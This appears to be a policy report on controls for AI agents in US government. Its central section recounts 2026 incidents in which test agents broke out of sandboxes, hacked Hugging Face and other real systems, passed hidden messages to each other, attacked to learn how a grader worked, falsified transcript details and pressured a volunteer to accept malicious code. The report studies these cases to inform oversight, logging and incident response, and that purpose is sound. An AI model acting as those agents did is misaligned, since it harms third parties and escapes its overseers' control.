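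The result assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action, though Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this varies between systems. If a reviewer would block the action 60% of the time, the figure falls to $4 million and the agency passes the test. It would also pass if the probability were 0.05% instead of 0.2%. Few agencies could distinguish those two probabilities using their own records, and Nagaraj and Lee say their numbers are only illustrative. The test is most useful for showing how much an official's confidence depends on a guess about p.

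Acting on their warning about shared models takes less data. An agency should not count ten agents built on the same model as ten independent risks, and agencies that buy the same model should not treat their risks as independent of each other's.

### NIST's unfinished standards

The six cyber agencies advised caution until standards mature but set no date, and NIST has not finished its standards for agents. Federal agencies choose the safeguards for a system that needs an ATO from NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Since August 2025 NIST has been planning overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for agents that work together.

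In early December 2026, both agent overlays were still proposals. The only outline NIST had released, in January, covers predictive AI. In it, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the standard controls for a moderate-impact system, so an agency with weak basic security would have to fix that first.

The project's title changed in October because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.

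An agency can start limiting its agents without the overlays, because the existing catalogue already covers least privilege and logging, and an official can make either a condition of an ATO. But agencies lack an agreed set of controls for agents, so two offices may authorise the same agent on very different terms. That makes it riskier for one to accept the other's ATO, as Hegseth wanted them to do.

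NIST's work on agent identity has moved faster. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project in February to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It asked whether an agent should have a lasting identity or a new one for each task, and whether its permissions should change as it works, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper received more than 600 responses.

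On 27 October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the nonprofit MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). They want every agent to have an identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, temporary access that is easy to revoke, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. They also want to separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, because "guardrails alone are insufficient" (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). In the pension case, the payment system should therefore enforce the limits, whatever instructions the model has received.

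NIST accepts that current technology does not fully satisfy all ten principles. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with worked examples. In mid-November, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed it as soliciting comments, with no closing date, on its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

The October practices for handling agent failures are complete but have a narrower purpose. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Under that definition, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If a fraudster's letter tricked the pension agent into redirecting a payment, the agency would have to treat it as an ordinary security incident.

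An executive at the security company Mitiga objected to that exclusion in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, published in TechRadar. He also complained that the list of things to monitor leaves out the identities and access tokens a deployed agent acts through. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the answer, but his point fits the pension agent well. The payment system's record of which identity changed which account is good evidence because the agent does not write it.

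According to the law firm Pillsbury, none of NIST's work on agents is binding regulation, but its frameworks often influence procurement standards. An agency could use its next contract to require a vendor to follow the identity principles long before NIST finishes its guide.

### The low-risk limit and military agents

Helping commanders choose targets is not a low-risk or non-sensitive task, so the Pentagon's launch of Agent Network on 25 June went beyond a limit that the NSA, one of its own agencies, had endorsed eight weeks earlier. The six agencies wrote in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in defence and support mission-critical work, but they neither exempted that work nor explained how the limit should apply to it.

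The Pentagon can point out that a commander makes the choice, which meets the agencies' separate advice that a person should approve high-impact actions. It can also say that the guidance is only advice. An officer given both the guidance and Hegseth's January order has to follow the order.

By Nagaraj and Lee's measures, Agent Network has fairly low autonomy as long as a commander reviews each recommendation, but it can contribute to deaths, which are irreversible. Several controls that protect pension records are of little use here, because staff cannot roll back a strike and holding every recommendation for a day would defeat the system's purpose.

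A rate limit could help more in targeting than in the pension office. If ten officers each need 20 minutes to check a target properly, they can check 30 an hour. Capping the agents' recommendations at 30 an hour would keep targets from arriving faster than the officers can check them. During a large enemy attack, commanders might reasonably want to lift the cap, which would trade some scrutiny for speed.

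The most reliable control is to give no agent a credential that can release a weapon. The Pentagon describes a similar limit when it says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. That limit is much stronger if the software enforces it than if it depends on instructions to staff. Either way, the limit would not stop a commander from approving a strike based on outdated data.

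## Agents that acted outside their limits, April to October 2026

The six cyber agencies used invented cases as examples in their May guidance. Over the next five months, AI companies, governments and reporters described real cases, the earliest from April, in which agents broke into systems, opened files or changed records they were not meant to touch. The cases differ in which limit failed, how long the failure went unnoticed, what damage followed and who told the people affected. Most happened in laboratory tests or training runs, and none involved an agent run by a US agency.

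### How a security test spread to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards used in its public products. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no internet access. But the sandbox let agents fetch software packages from an internal server that could reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

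From 8 July the agents exploited flaws in the server to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test and found login credentials that some of its users had exposed publicly. On 11 July they began breaking into the company's production systems.

The agents also used the server to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

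Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to generate the answers without doing the exercise, but they believed a grader would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

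The attack could happen without anyone wanting it. Some agents noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

An agency could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose a letter to the pension agency contains an illegible account number. If the agent can close the case only by entering a number, it has no legitimate way to finish, and a persistent agent might search records it was never meant to open. Letting it return the letter to a clerk would take about five minutes of the clerk's time.

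### Which limits failed

In hacking exercises that an outside firm, Irregular, ran for Anthropic, Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's network. Anthropic thought the models had no internet access, and the instructions told them so, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models therefore had no barrier to get through. They found real systems online, treated them as part of the exercise and broke into three organisations using basic methods, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

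A government office could easily make this kind of mistake. Developers might test the pension agent on what they believe is a copy of the payment records, when its credential gives it access to the live system. The agent could then redirect real pensions even if it followed every instruction correctly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents open internet access to learn what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. It did not tell the agents to avoid contacting real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that testers had not previously thought models with safety training needed such instructions. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it.

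Other agents encountered limits set by website owners. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "found a way around those blocks".

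OpenAI's agents also misused US government websites over the summer. One found login credentials that someone had exposed online for a Census Bureau site and used them to obtain data. Others copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it on an online forum. Transluce, an AI security firm, said that another agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. OpenAI confirmed the first two cases and was still investigating the third when the news broke in late September.

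Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites connected with the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* noted that Transluce could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Those cases therefore do not belong in a count of OpenAI's failures.

An Australian's AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described the case in a notice on 11 August as an example of an agent that achieves its goal in a way the user did not intend.

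| Incident | Limit that failed | Time until the operator noticed | Known damage | Who told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Network isolation | 8 days, plus a day to identify the victim | Intrusion on 41 servers; theft of credentials and private code | Hugging Face found the attack itself; OpenAI explained it on 20 July |
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal, 18 June | The portal's access restrictions | About two months | Access to non-public files; no evidence of access to patient records | OpenAI, after 84 days |
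| OpenAI's agents on US government sites, summer | Rules on logins and use of the sites | Unclear | No evidence of access to sensitive data | OpenAI, by late September |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | Internet access that testers believed was off | At least 12 weeks in the earliest case | Theft of credentials; access to several hundred database rows; malicious code on 15 systems | Anthropic, three days after finding the incidents |
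| UK institute's tests, 25–28 July | No rule against acting on real people online | 3 days | No real-world harm found | The institute and GitHub |
| Gym-booking assistant, reported 10 August | Booking rules | Unclear | One customer's place on a waiting list | Unclear |

### How long the agents went unnoticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its technical report gives the dates. In late May, one team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the security test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, closed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.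 The agents were back online on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. One group had seen agents communicating and another was repairing a compromised server, but nobody connected the two in time. The same could happen in a federal agency, where one person may approve an agent's use and another its security.

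OpenAI learned what its agents had done partly from the victim, Hugging Face, which discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack. Willison (2026) called this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

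Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers. In a similar attack on an agency, staff who checked an agent's logs every morning could miss the whole escalation.

Stopping the agents also took longer than finding them. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another copy. A stop switch works only on copies the operator knows about, which is one reason to keep a complete register of agents.

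These dates come mainly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company detected or handled the incident, and most of their evidence covers 7 to 13 July. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The test agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers checked. But Hugging Face independently confirmed in its announcement that it found the attack before OpenAI did.

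Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. The earliest dated from April, but staff started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. They reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents on 24 July. The incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. Reviewers reading 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. An agency therefore needs automatic alerts as well as random checks, at least for actions that should never happen, such as a connection to an unknown computer.

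The UK institute did better because it had an alert of this kind. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all related tests within an hour. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and the institute says monitoring designed for the tests could have caught them sooner.

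Australia's systems never detected the Medicare breach. Albanese said an investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### What damage followed

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials for other parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents reached was in five datasets related to security testing, and that its public models and other public material were unaffected. Those findings appear in FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a commentary by a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI.

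The agents therefore did much less damage than their access allowed. An agent with administrator access to a group of servers could have deleted or altered far more. The agents seem to have left most of what they could reach alone because it was no use to them in the test. That is poor protection for an agency, because an agent with a different goal might have a reason to change it.

One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package intended for a fictional company. The package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm that the model had not targeted, and the model used credentials it obtained there to get further into the firm's infrastructure. At another organisation, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

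In the UK tests, a volunteer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment. The institute found no real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. An agency that connects agents to each other could lose this protection, since another agent might accept such code.

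Whether damage is reversible can depend on who tries to reverse it. The gym's assistant could not restore the other customer to the waiting list, but an employee with access to the booking system probably could, if someone reported the problem before the class filled up.

### Who told the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the attack, but it did not tell Australia about the Medicare breach until nearly three months after it happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the *Guardian* and TechCrunch, says that OpenAI found the Medicare activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and test runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore did not know about the breach for roughly the first two months, and took almost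 four weeks to notify the agency after finding it.

The message was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September, but did not ask OpenAI for more details until 22 September. Emails and text messages later showed delays within the Australian government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

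OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. There is a reasonable case for checking first, since false alarms take up an agency's time, but Services Australia could have used a short, uncertain warning in August to search its own logs and close the gap in the portal. Organisations often delete logs after a set period, so some of the evidence needed to check a complete account may be gone by the time it arrives.

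Anthropic acted faster once it had identified the incidents, writing to the three organisations three days later, on 27 July. It had reached only two of them by the time it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The UK institute notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing its report, and worked with it to inform the users the agent had contacted.

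OpenAI was slower to disclose activity that fell short of hacking. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reported that the company's agents had used the wiki as a message board and that the company kept this quiet for weeks. Researchers then found that agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was dealing with the most severe first. Repairing the most severe problems first makes sense, but owners of small websites need to know about a problem before they can protect their sites.

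### How far the evidence applies to agency work

The UK institute ran its test 122 times across seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for Sol.

An agency should not use either percentage as a forecast. The institute had switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, left the internet open and set a hard hacking task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task to succeed, although agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of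 the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, and OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own safeguards. Neither claim is an independent finding. The UK institute has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, but the gym case shows that an agent in ordinary use can also break another system's rules. The Medicare breach is harder to classify because OpenAI found it among its training and test records, but the agent was doing research that an ordinary user might request.

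The companies also disagree about what went wrong. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' behaviour, because it had given the models false information about their surroundings. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Anthropic's explanation fits two of its three cases fairly well. It fits the third less well, because all four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the system was real, and none stopped because of it.

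Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model in the group stopped when it realised that its target was real, but that was only one run. Mythos 5 also had safety training and was newer than Opus 4.7, yet it took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK tests. An agency might reasonably hope that later models will behave better, but it shouldn't widen an agent's access based on that hope.

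Another difference is that the test agents had to break into the systems they damaged, whereas an agency gives its agent working credentials on the first day. The pension agent can change the wrong record without any hacking skill. The laboratory cases are therefore better evidence of whether isolation and monitoring work against a persistent agent than of how often an agent will misuse access it already has.

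### What is known about US agencies

It is unclear whether any US agency's own agent has failed seriously. None of the seven practices in M-25-21 requires an agency to publish its agents' failures, and most wrong trademark codes or badly summarised tax cases would never make the news. A lack of published failures would therefore be weak evidence that the agents work well.

In a well-known federal AI incident, Madhu Gottumukkala, while acting director of CISA, uploaded sensitive contracting documents to ChatGPT and set off several security warnings, according to a Politico report cited in Coyer's *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*. CISA said he had temporary permission to use the chatbot. The warnings worked as intended, but a person decided to upload the documents, so the case doesn't show how an agent behaves when nobody is directing each step.

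When OpenAI's activity on US government websites became public, the agencies mainly addressed whether it had caused damage. The Education Department said its reviews had found no effect on its website or databases. The Commerce Department said the Census data was already public. The SEC was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported the disclosure on 26 September, two days after news of the Medicare breach. The agencies may have taken further steps after that.

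The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October cover much of what went wrong in July, but agencies do not have to adopt them. By early December it was unclear whether any civilian agency had reduced its own agents' access or changed its monitoring because of the incidents.

Elected officials have put most of their questions to OpenAI. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised the company for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. Representative Casar (2026) called its answers to his questions insufficient and complained that it had not released the agents' logs. Senator Blumenthal (2026) was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

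Wijk and colleagues give a more favourable account of their access. They say that OpenAI was very forthcoming, invited them back twice and made no important redactions beyond those they noted. But OpenAI defined the scope of their work, and they acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in when making some editing decisions. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it is not enough to settle whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June.

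Agencies could do much without waiting for those answers. Security experts interviewed for Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) largely rejected the idea that agents had made the government's existing security methods obsolete. One warned that agencies outside national security, which often have weaker defences, were "very much at risk". The Census case supports both views. The agent got in with a login that someone had left exposed online, and cancelling that login would have kept it out.

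## Records that let a failure be reproduced, August 2026

OpenAI learned of its agent's Medicare breach about two months late, and only because it still had records of earlier runs to search. A federal agency may discover a wrong payment just as late. If the retired civil servant's pension goes to a stranger in June and she complains in August, the agency has to find out what its agent did, why, and whether changing the software will prevent a repeat. In August 2026, the National Archives told agencies which AI materials they must preserve, but it let them decide whether to keep much of this evidence.

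### Why the same letter may not fail twice

A setting called temperature controls the randomness in a model's output. At zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but hosted models still give varying answers to the same input. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and the batch size affects the results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted. The pension agent could therefore misread a letter at a busy hour and read it correctly at a quiet one.

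*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often failures recur. The researchers took 536 failed attempts at web tasks by three multi-agent systems and ran each task three more times at temperature zero. The same failure returned in 68% of the reruns, but only 41% of the original failures returned in all three. Many of the other reruns must have failed in a new way, because restarting the whole task gave a correct result within three attempts for at most 6.9% of the failures. The researchers used a single model, so a pension office might see quite different rates.

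Outside data also changes. By August the agent has overwritten the pensioner's old account number, and a clerk may have corrected the record since, so a developer who reran her letter would be using a different record. The carry-over fault would not recur if the developer reran her letter alone with an empty memory. If the vendor has replaced the model since June, the developer is also testing a different agent.

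### What to keep from one wrong payment change

The payment system's log might show only that the agent entered a new account number at 10:14, and investigators need much more than that to explain the entry.

| What to keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The instructions and tool descriptions that the model received | Whether the agency's own wording led to the error |
| The exact model version and settings | Whether the error followed an update |
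| The letter, other retrieved documents and the agent's memory | Whether the number came from a forged letter or from the previous payee |
| Every tool call and reply in order, with errors and retries | Whether a lookup returned the wrong record or the agent wrote the wrong number |
| The payee's record before and after the change | What staff have to restore |
| The agent's identity and its permissions at that moment | Why the payment system accepted the change |
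| Any approval, with the time and what the reviewer saw | Whether a person had a chance to notice |

A record of only the outcome can hide large differences in how an agent reached it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 that had handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Given a trade with a negative price, it quarantined the record all three times but called the tool for alerting a person only once.

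A log can also be wrong. Khatchadourian found that his logs gave a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although his software had never sent them that setting. The software had also rewritten the logs of cases where the decision varied, the ones an investigator would most want to read, and left the tools' replies blank. An agency should record what it actually sent to the model and store the record where neither the agent nor later software can edit it.

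Most agencies cannot consistently reconstruct how an AI system came to trigger an action, according to *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, a FedScoop commentary by a retired FBI cyber agent who now runs his own company. He gave no figures, so it is hard to know how many agencies have the problem.

### Reading, replaying and rerunning

The trace shows what happened in one run. It might show that the lookup tool returned the right record but the agent then used the account number from the previous letter. That is usually enough to correct the record and give the pensioner an explanation. The trace can't show how often the agent makes this mistake, or whether different instructions would have prevented it.

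In a full replay, developers rerun the surrounding software but feed it the recorded replies from the model and the tools. The failure then recurs every time, provided the log covers everything that could vary. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a more useful version, in which developers run chosen steps live with new code and take the rest from the recording. One of its six test cases involves a payout to a substituted account. Developers replay the model's original bad request and run the payout tool live with a new check on account numbers. If the tool now refuses, the check works against that request. They need to do this on a copy of the system, because an ineffective check would let the payment through again.

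The tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code in all six cases. Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools to check whether the tests would catch a damaged repair. The tests caught every alteration that let the recorded bad action through. But 110 of the alterations could not have been caught with these recordings, mostly because they affected situations that the recorded case never reached, so a successful replay of one pensioner's letter is little evidence that the next letter will be handled correctly. The cases were also small, the models were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote both the failures and the tests, so their results show that the method can work but not how many faults an agency would catch.

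Replay cannot test new instructions to the model, because the model's recorded replies were responses to the old ones. To test new instructions, developers have to rerun the task with the model live. They also need a working copy of the payment records, because the model may make new requests for which no reply was recorded.

Developers can start such reruns partway through a recorded case to find the step that went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that reruns a case many times from each step to find the last point at which a fresh decision could still have led to the right result. If the pension agent gets the number right in 45 of 50 reruns that start when it reads the letter, but in none that start after it has drafted the change, the mistake lies in the reading, and the later step that wrote to the payment record only carried it out. Shah tested the method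 on artificial cases with known causes, so it has not yet been shown to work on an agency's real failures.

Starting a rerun from recorded steps makes it easier to reproduce a failure but doesn't guarantee it. In a study by Luan and colleagues, this method raised the share of reruns with the same failure from 68% to 81%, and the share of cases that failed the same way all three times from 41% to 52%.

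### How many clean reruns show that a fix works

Suppose the agent enters a wrong account number in 5% of its runs on a smudged letter. The developers reword its instructions, rerun the letter once and get the right number. With the old wording, they would still have got the right number 95% of the time, so the rerun is almost no evidence that the new wording helped.

If a fault occurs with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the developers need enough clean runs that a 5% fault would have stayed hidden no more than 5% of the time:

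0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means 59 clean runs. Lower limits take many more.

| To show that the fault rate is below | Clean runs needed | Time at six seconds a run | Wrong changes a day at that rate, over 4,800 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 minutes | 240 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 minutes | 48 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 hours | about 5 |

An agent that still fails in 1% of runs would pass the 59-run test 55% of the time (0.99^59 ≈ 0.553), so passing does not mean that the fault is gone.

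Developers should also choose the number of runs before they start. If they test ten ineffective rewordings with 59 runs each, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will pass by luck. If they want to allow up to one failure, they need 93 runs to reach the same confidence.

All of this applies only to the conditions they reproduce. Clean runs on one smudged letter are weak evidence about other letters.

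The number of runs needed also depends on where the developers put the fix. If the payment software refuses any account number that isn't in the payee's letter, the same input always gives the same result, so one replay of the bad request is enough to test that case. A reworded instruction only changes the odds of failure, so testing it takes the 59 runs or more. This is a good reason to put a fix in ordinary software when possible.

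### What the National Archives told agencies to keep

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, an output or a log is a record depends on how the agency uses it, for example whether the agency relies on it for a decision, circulates it or builds it into an agency system.

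The Archives listed five common uses of AI. In all of them, a person asks a model for something, such as a summary or a first draft. The Archives did not discuss agents that take actions, though it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

The pensioner's new account number is surely a federal record, because it sits in an agency system and determines where her money goes. The status of the trace behind it is less clear. According to the Archives, a log of employees' activity inside an AI system is not a federal record just because the agency keeps it, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. That works when managers already suspect an employee, as in the Archives' example, but works badly when nobody has noticed the error. If the pension agency deletes its traces after 30 days and the pensioner complains after 60, the trace will be gone before an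 investigation starts.

The Archives set no special retention period for agent logs. It pointed agencies to existing schedules, two of which permit quick disposal. One covers "transitory" records, which an agency needs for less than 180 days and not to meet financial or legal obligations. The agency may destroy these when it no longer needs them. The other covers "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record and may be destroyed as soon as that record exists. An agency that treated the trace as an intermediary step towards the payment change could delete it within seconds.

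A careful records officer would probably object, because the agency may need the trace to settle what it owes the pensioner. The Archives requires agencies' policies to protect the financial and legal rights of people affected by their actions. It also suggested that an agency might keep the prompts its staff use to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in case it later has to defend the search. The pension agency can decide whether to adopt the same rule for its agent.

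In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, published in the legal journal Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warned that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". When an AI agent makes an unrecorded decision, the agency itself cannot see how it was made either, because no employee remembers making it.

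### What security logs add

Security rules fill part of the gap. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (memo M-26-14, 22 May 2026) requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The logs must let investigators determine which identity performed an operation, what data it read, changed or destroyed, and whether anyone's privileges changed. The memo covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems or certain defence and intelligence systems, so it may well not apply to Agent Network.

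If the pension agent has its own identity, these logs should show that it changed her record and when. But Vought did not require agencies to keep prompts, model versions or tool outputs, so an agency could comply fully and still be unable to explain why the agent made the change or to reproduce the failure.

The required period is also shorter than under the previous rule, which called for 12 months of active storage and 18 months of cold storage for priority logs, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. A year is long enough for a missing pension payment, which the pensioner will notice within weeks. But if an agent entered the wrong tax withholding in January and the pensioner found out when she filed her return in April of the following year, the security rule would no longer require the logs, though other records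 schedules might.

Agencies had until 18 November to submit their logging plans, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). An agency could add agent traces to its plan without waiting for a new rule.

### When the old model is no longer available

The National Archives does not count commercial models as federal records unless the agency has significantly modified them, so its guidance does not otherwise require an agency to preserve the model behind a failure. The vendor usually holds the only copy. Hegseth's order calls for deploying new models within 30 days of release, so a Pentagon office that discovers an error after two months may have changed models twice.

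Investigators could still read the trace, replay the recorded replies and test a repair to the surrounding software. But without the old model, they could not estimate how often it made the mistake or learn whether better instructions would have prevented it. The pension agency can tolerate this loss because it mainly needs to know whether its current agent makes the same mistake, and it can find other affected pensioners by checking their records. The old model matters more if the agency and the vendor dispute who caused the error, or if investigators need to know why an agent recommended a target.

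Frequent updates also make saved failures more useful. An agency with 200 recorded failures could run each one 59 times on a new model in about 20 hours at the pension agent's normal speed. An agency can therefore retest thoroughly within the Pentagon's deadline, at least for office agents, but only if it has saved the cases.

An agency could preserve more of the evidence by requiring the vendor by contract to identify the exact model version in every reply, give notice before retiring that version, and keep a copy it can restore for an investigation for as long as the agency keeps its logs. Trump's June memo requires approval for changes to national security agencies' models, but that approval does not by itself keep the old version available.

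FOIA generally does not cover material that only a private company holds, so an agency's contractual right to retrieve or export AI records may affect whether the public can obtain them, according to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*. The same right would let the agency's own investigators see those records, including logs, without relying on the vendor's goodwill.

An agency can avoid some of this dependence by downloading and keeping an open-weight model, but it would still need to control the randomness in the model's outputs. In Khatchadourian's records, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI ran locally at temperature zero with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices), yet it made the same decision in all eight trials on only 86% of compliance cases. Special serving software can make outputs repeatable, with an average slowdown of about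 34% in the tests described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). To reproduce a failure exactly, the agency would need to have already been using that software in its daily work when the failure happened.

### The cost of keeping everything

One agent's text records take up little storage. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that a long agent task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each pension letter produced that much text, at about four bytes a token, 4,800 letters a day would take up roughly 1.9 gigabytes, or 480 gigabytes over 250 working days, which fits on an ordinary disk. Recording also barely slows an agent. Chawla and Koul measured a delay of 23 millionths of a second per step.

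Logging costs more when an agency collects logs from thousands of systems and keeps them all instantly searchable. Vought wrote that the previous rule had made agencies retain vast quantities of data "without clear utility", at a cost most could not justify. An agency can keep recent logs searchable and move older ones to cheaper storage. It could also keep full traces for a year when an agent changes payments, but for only a month when it drafts internal summaries.

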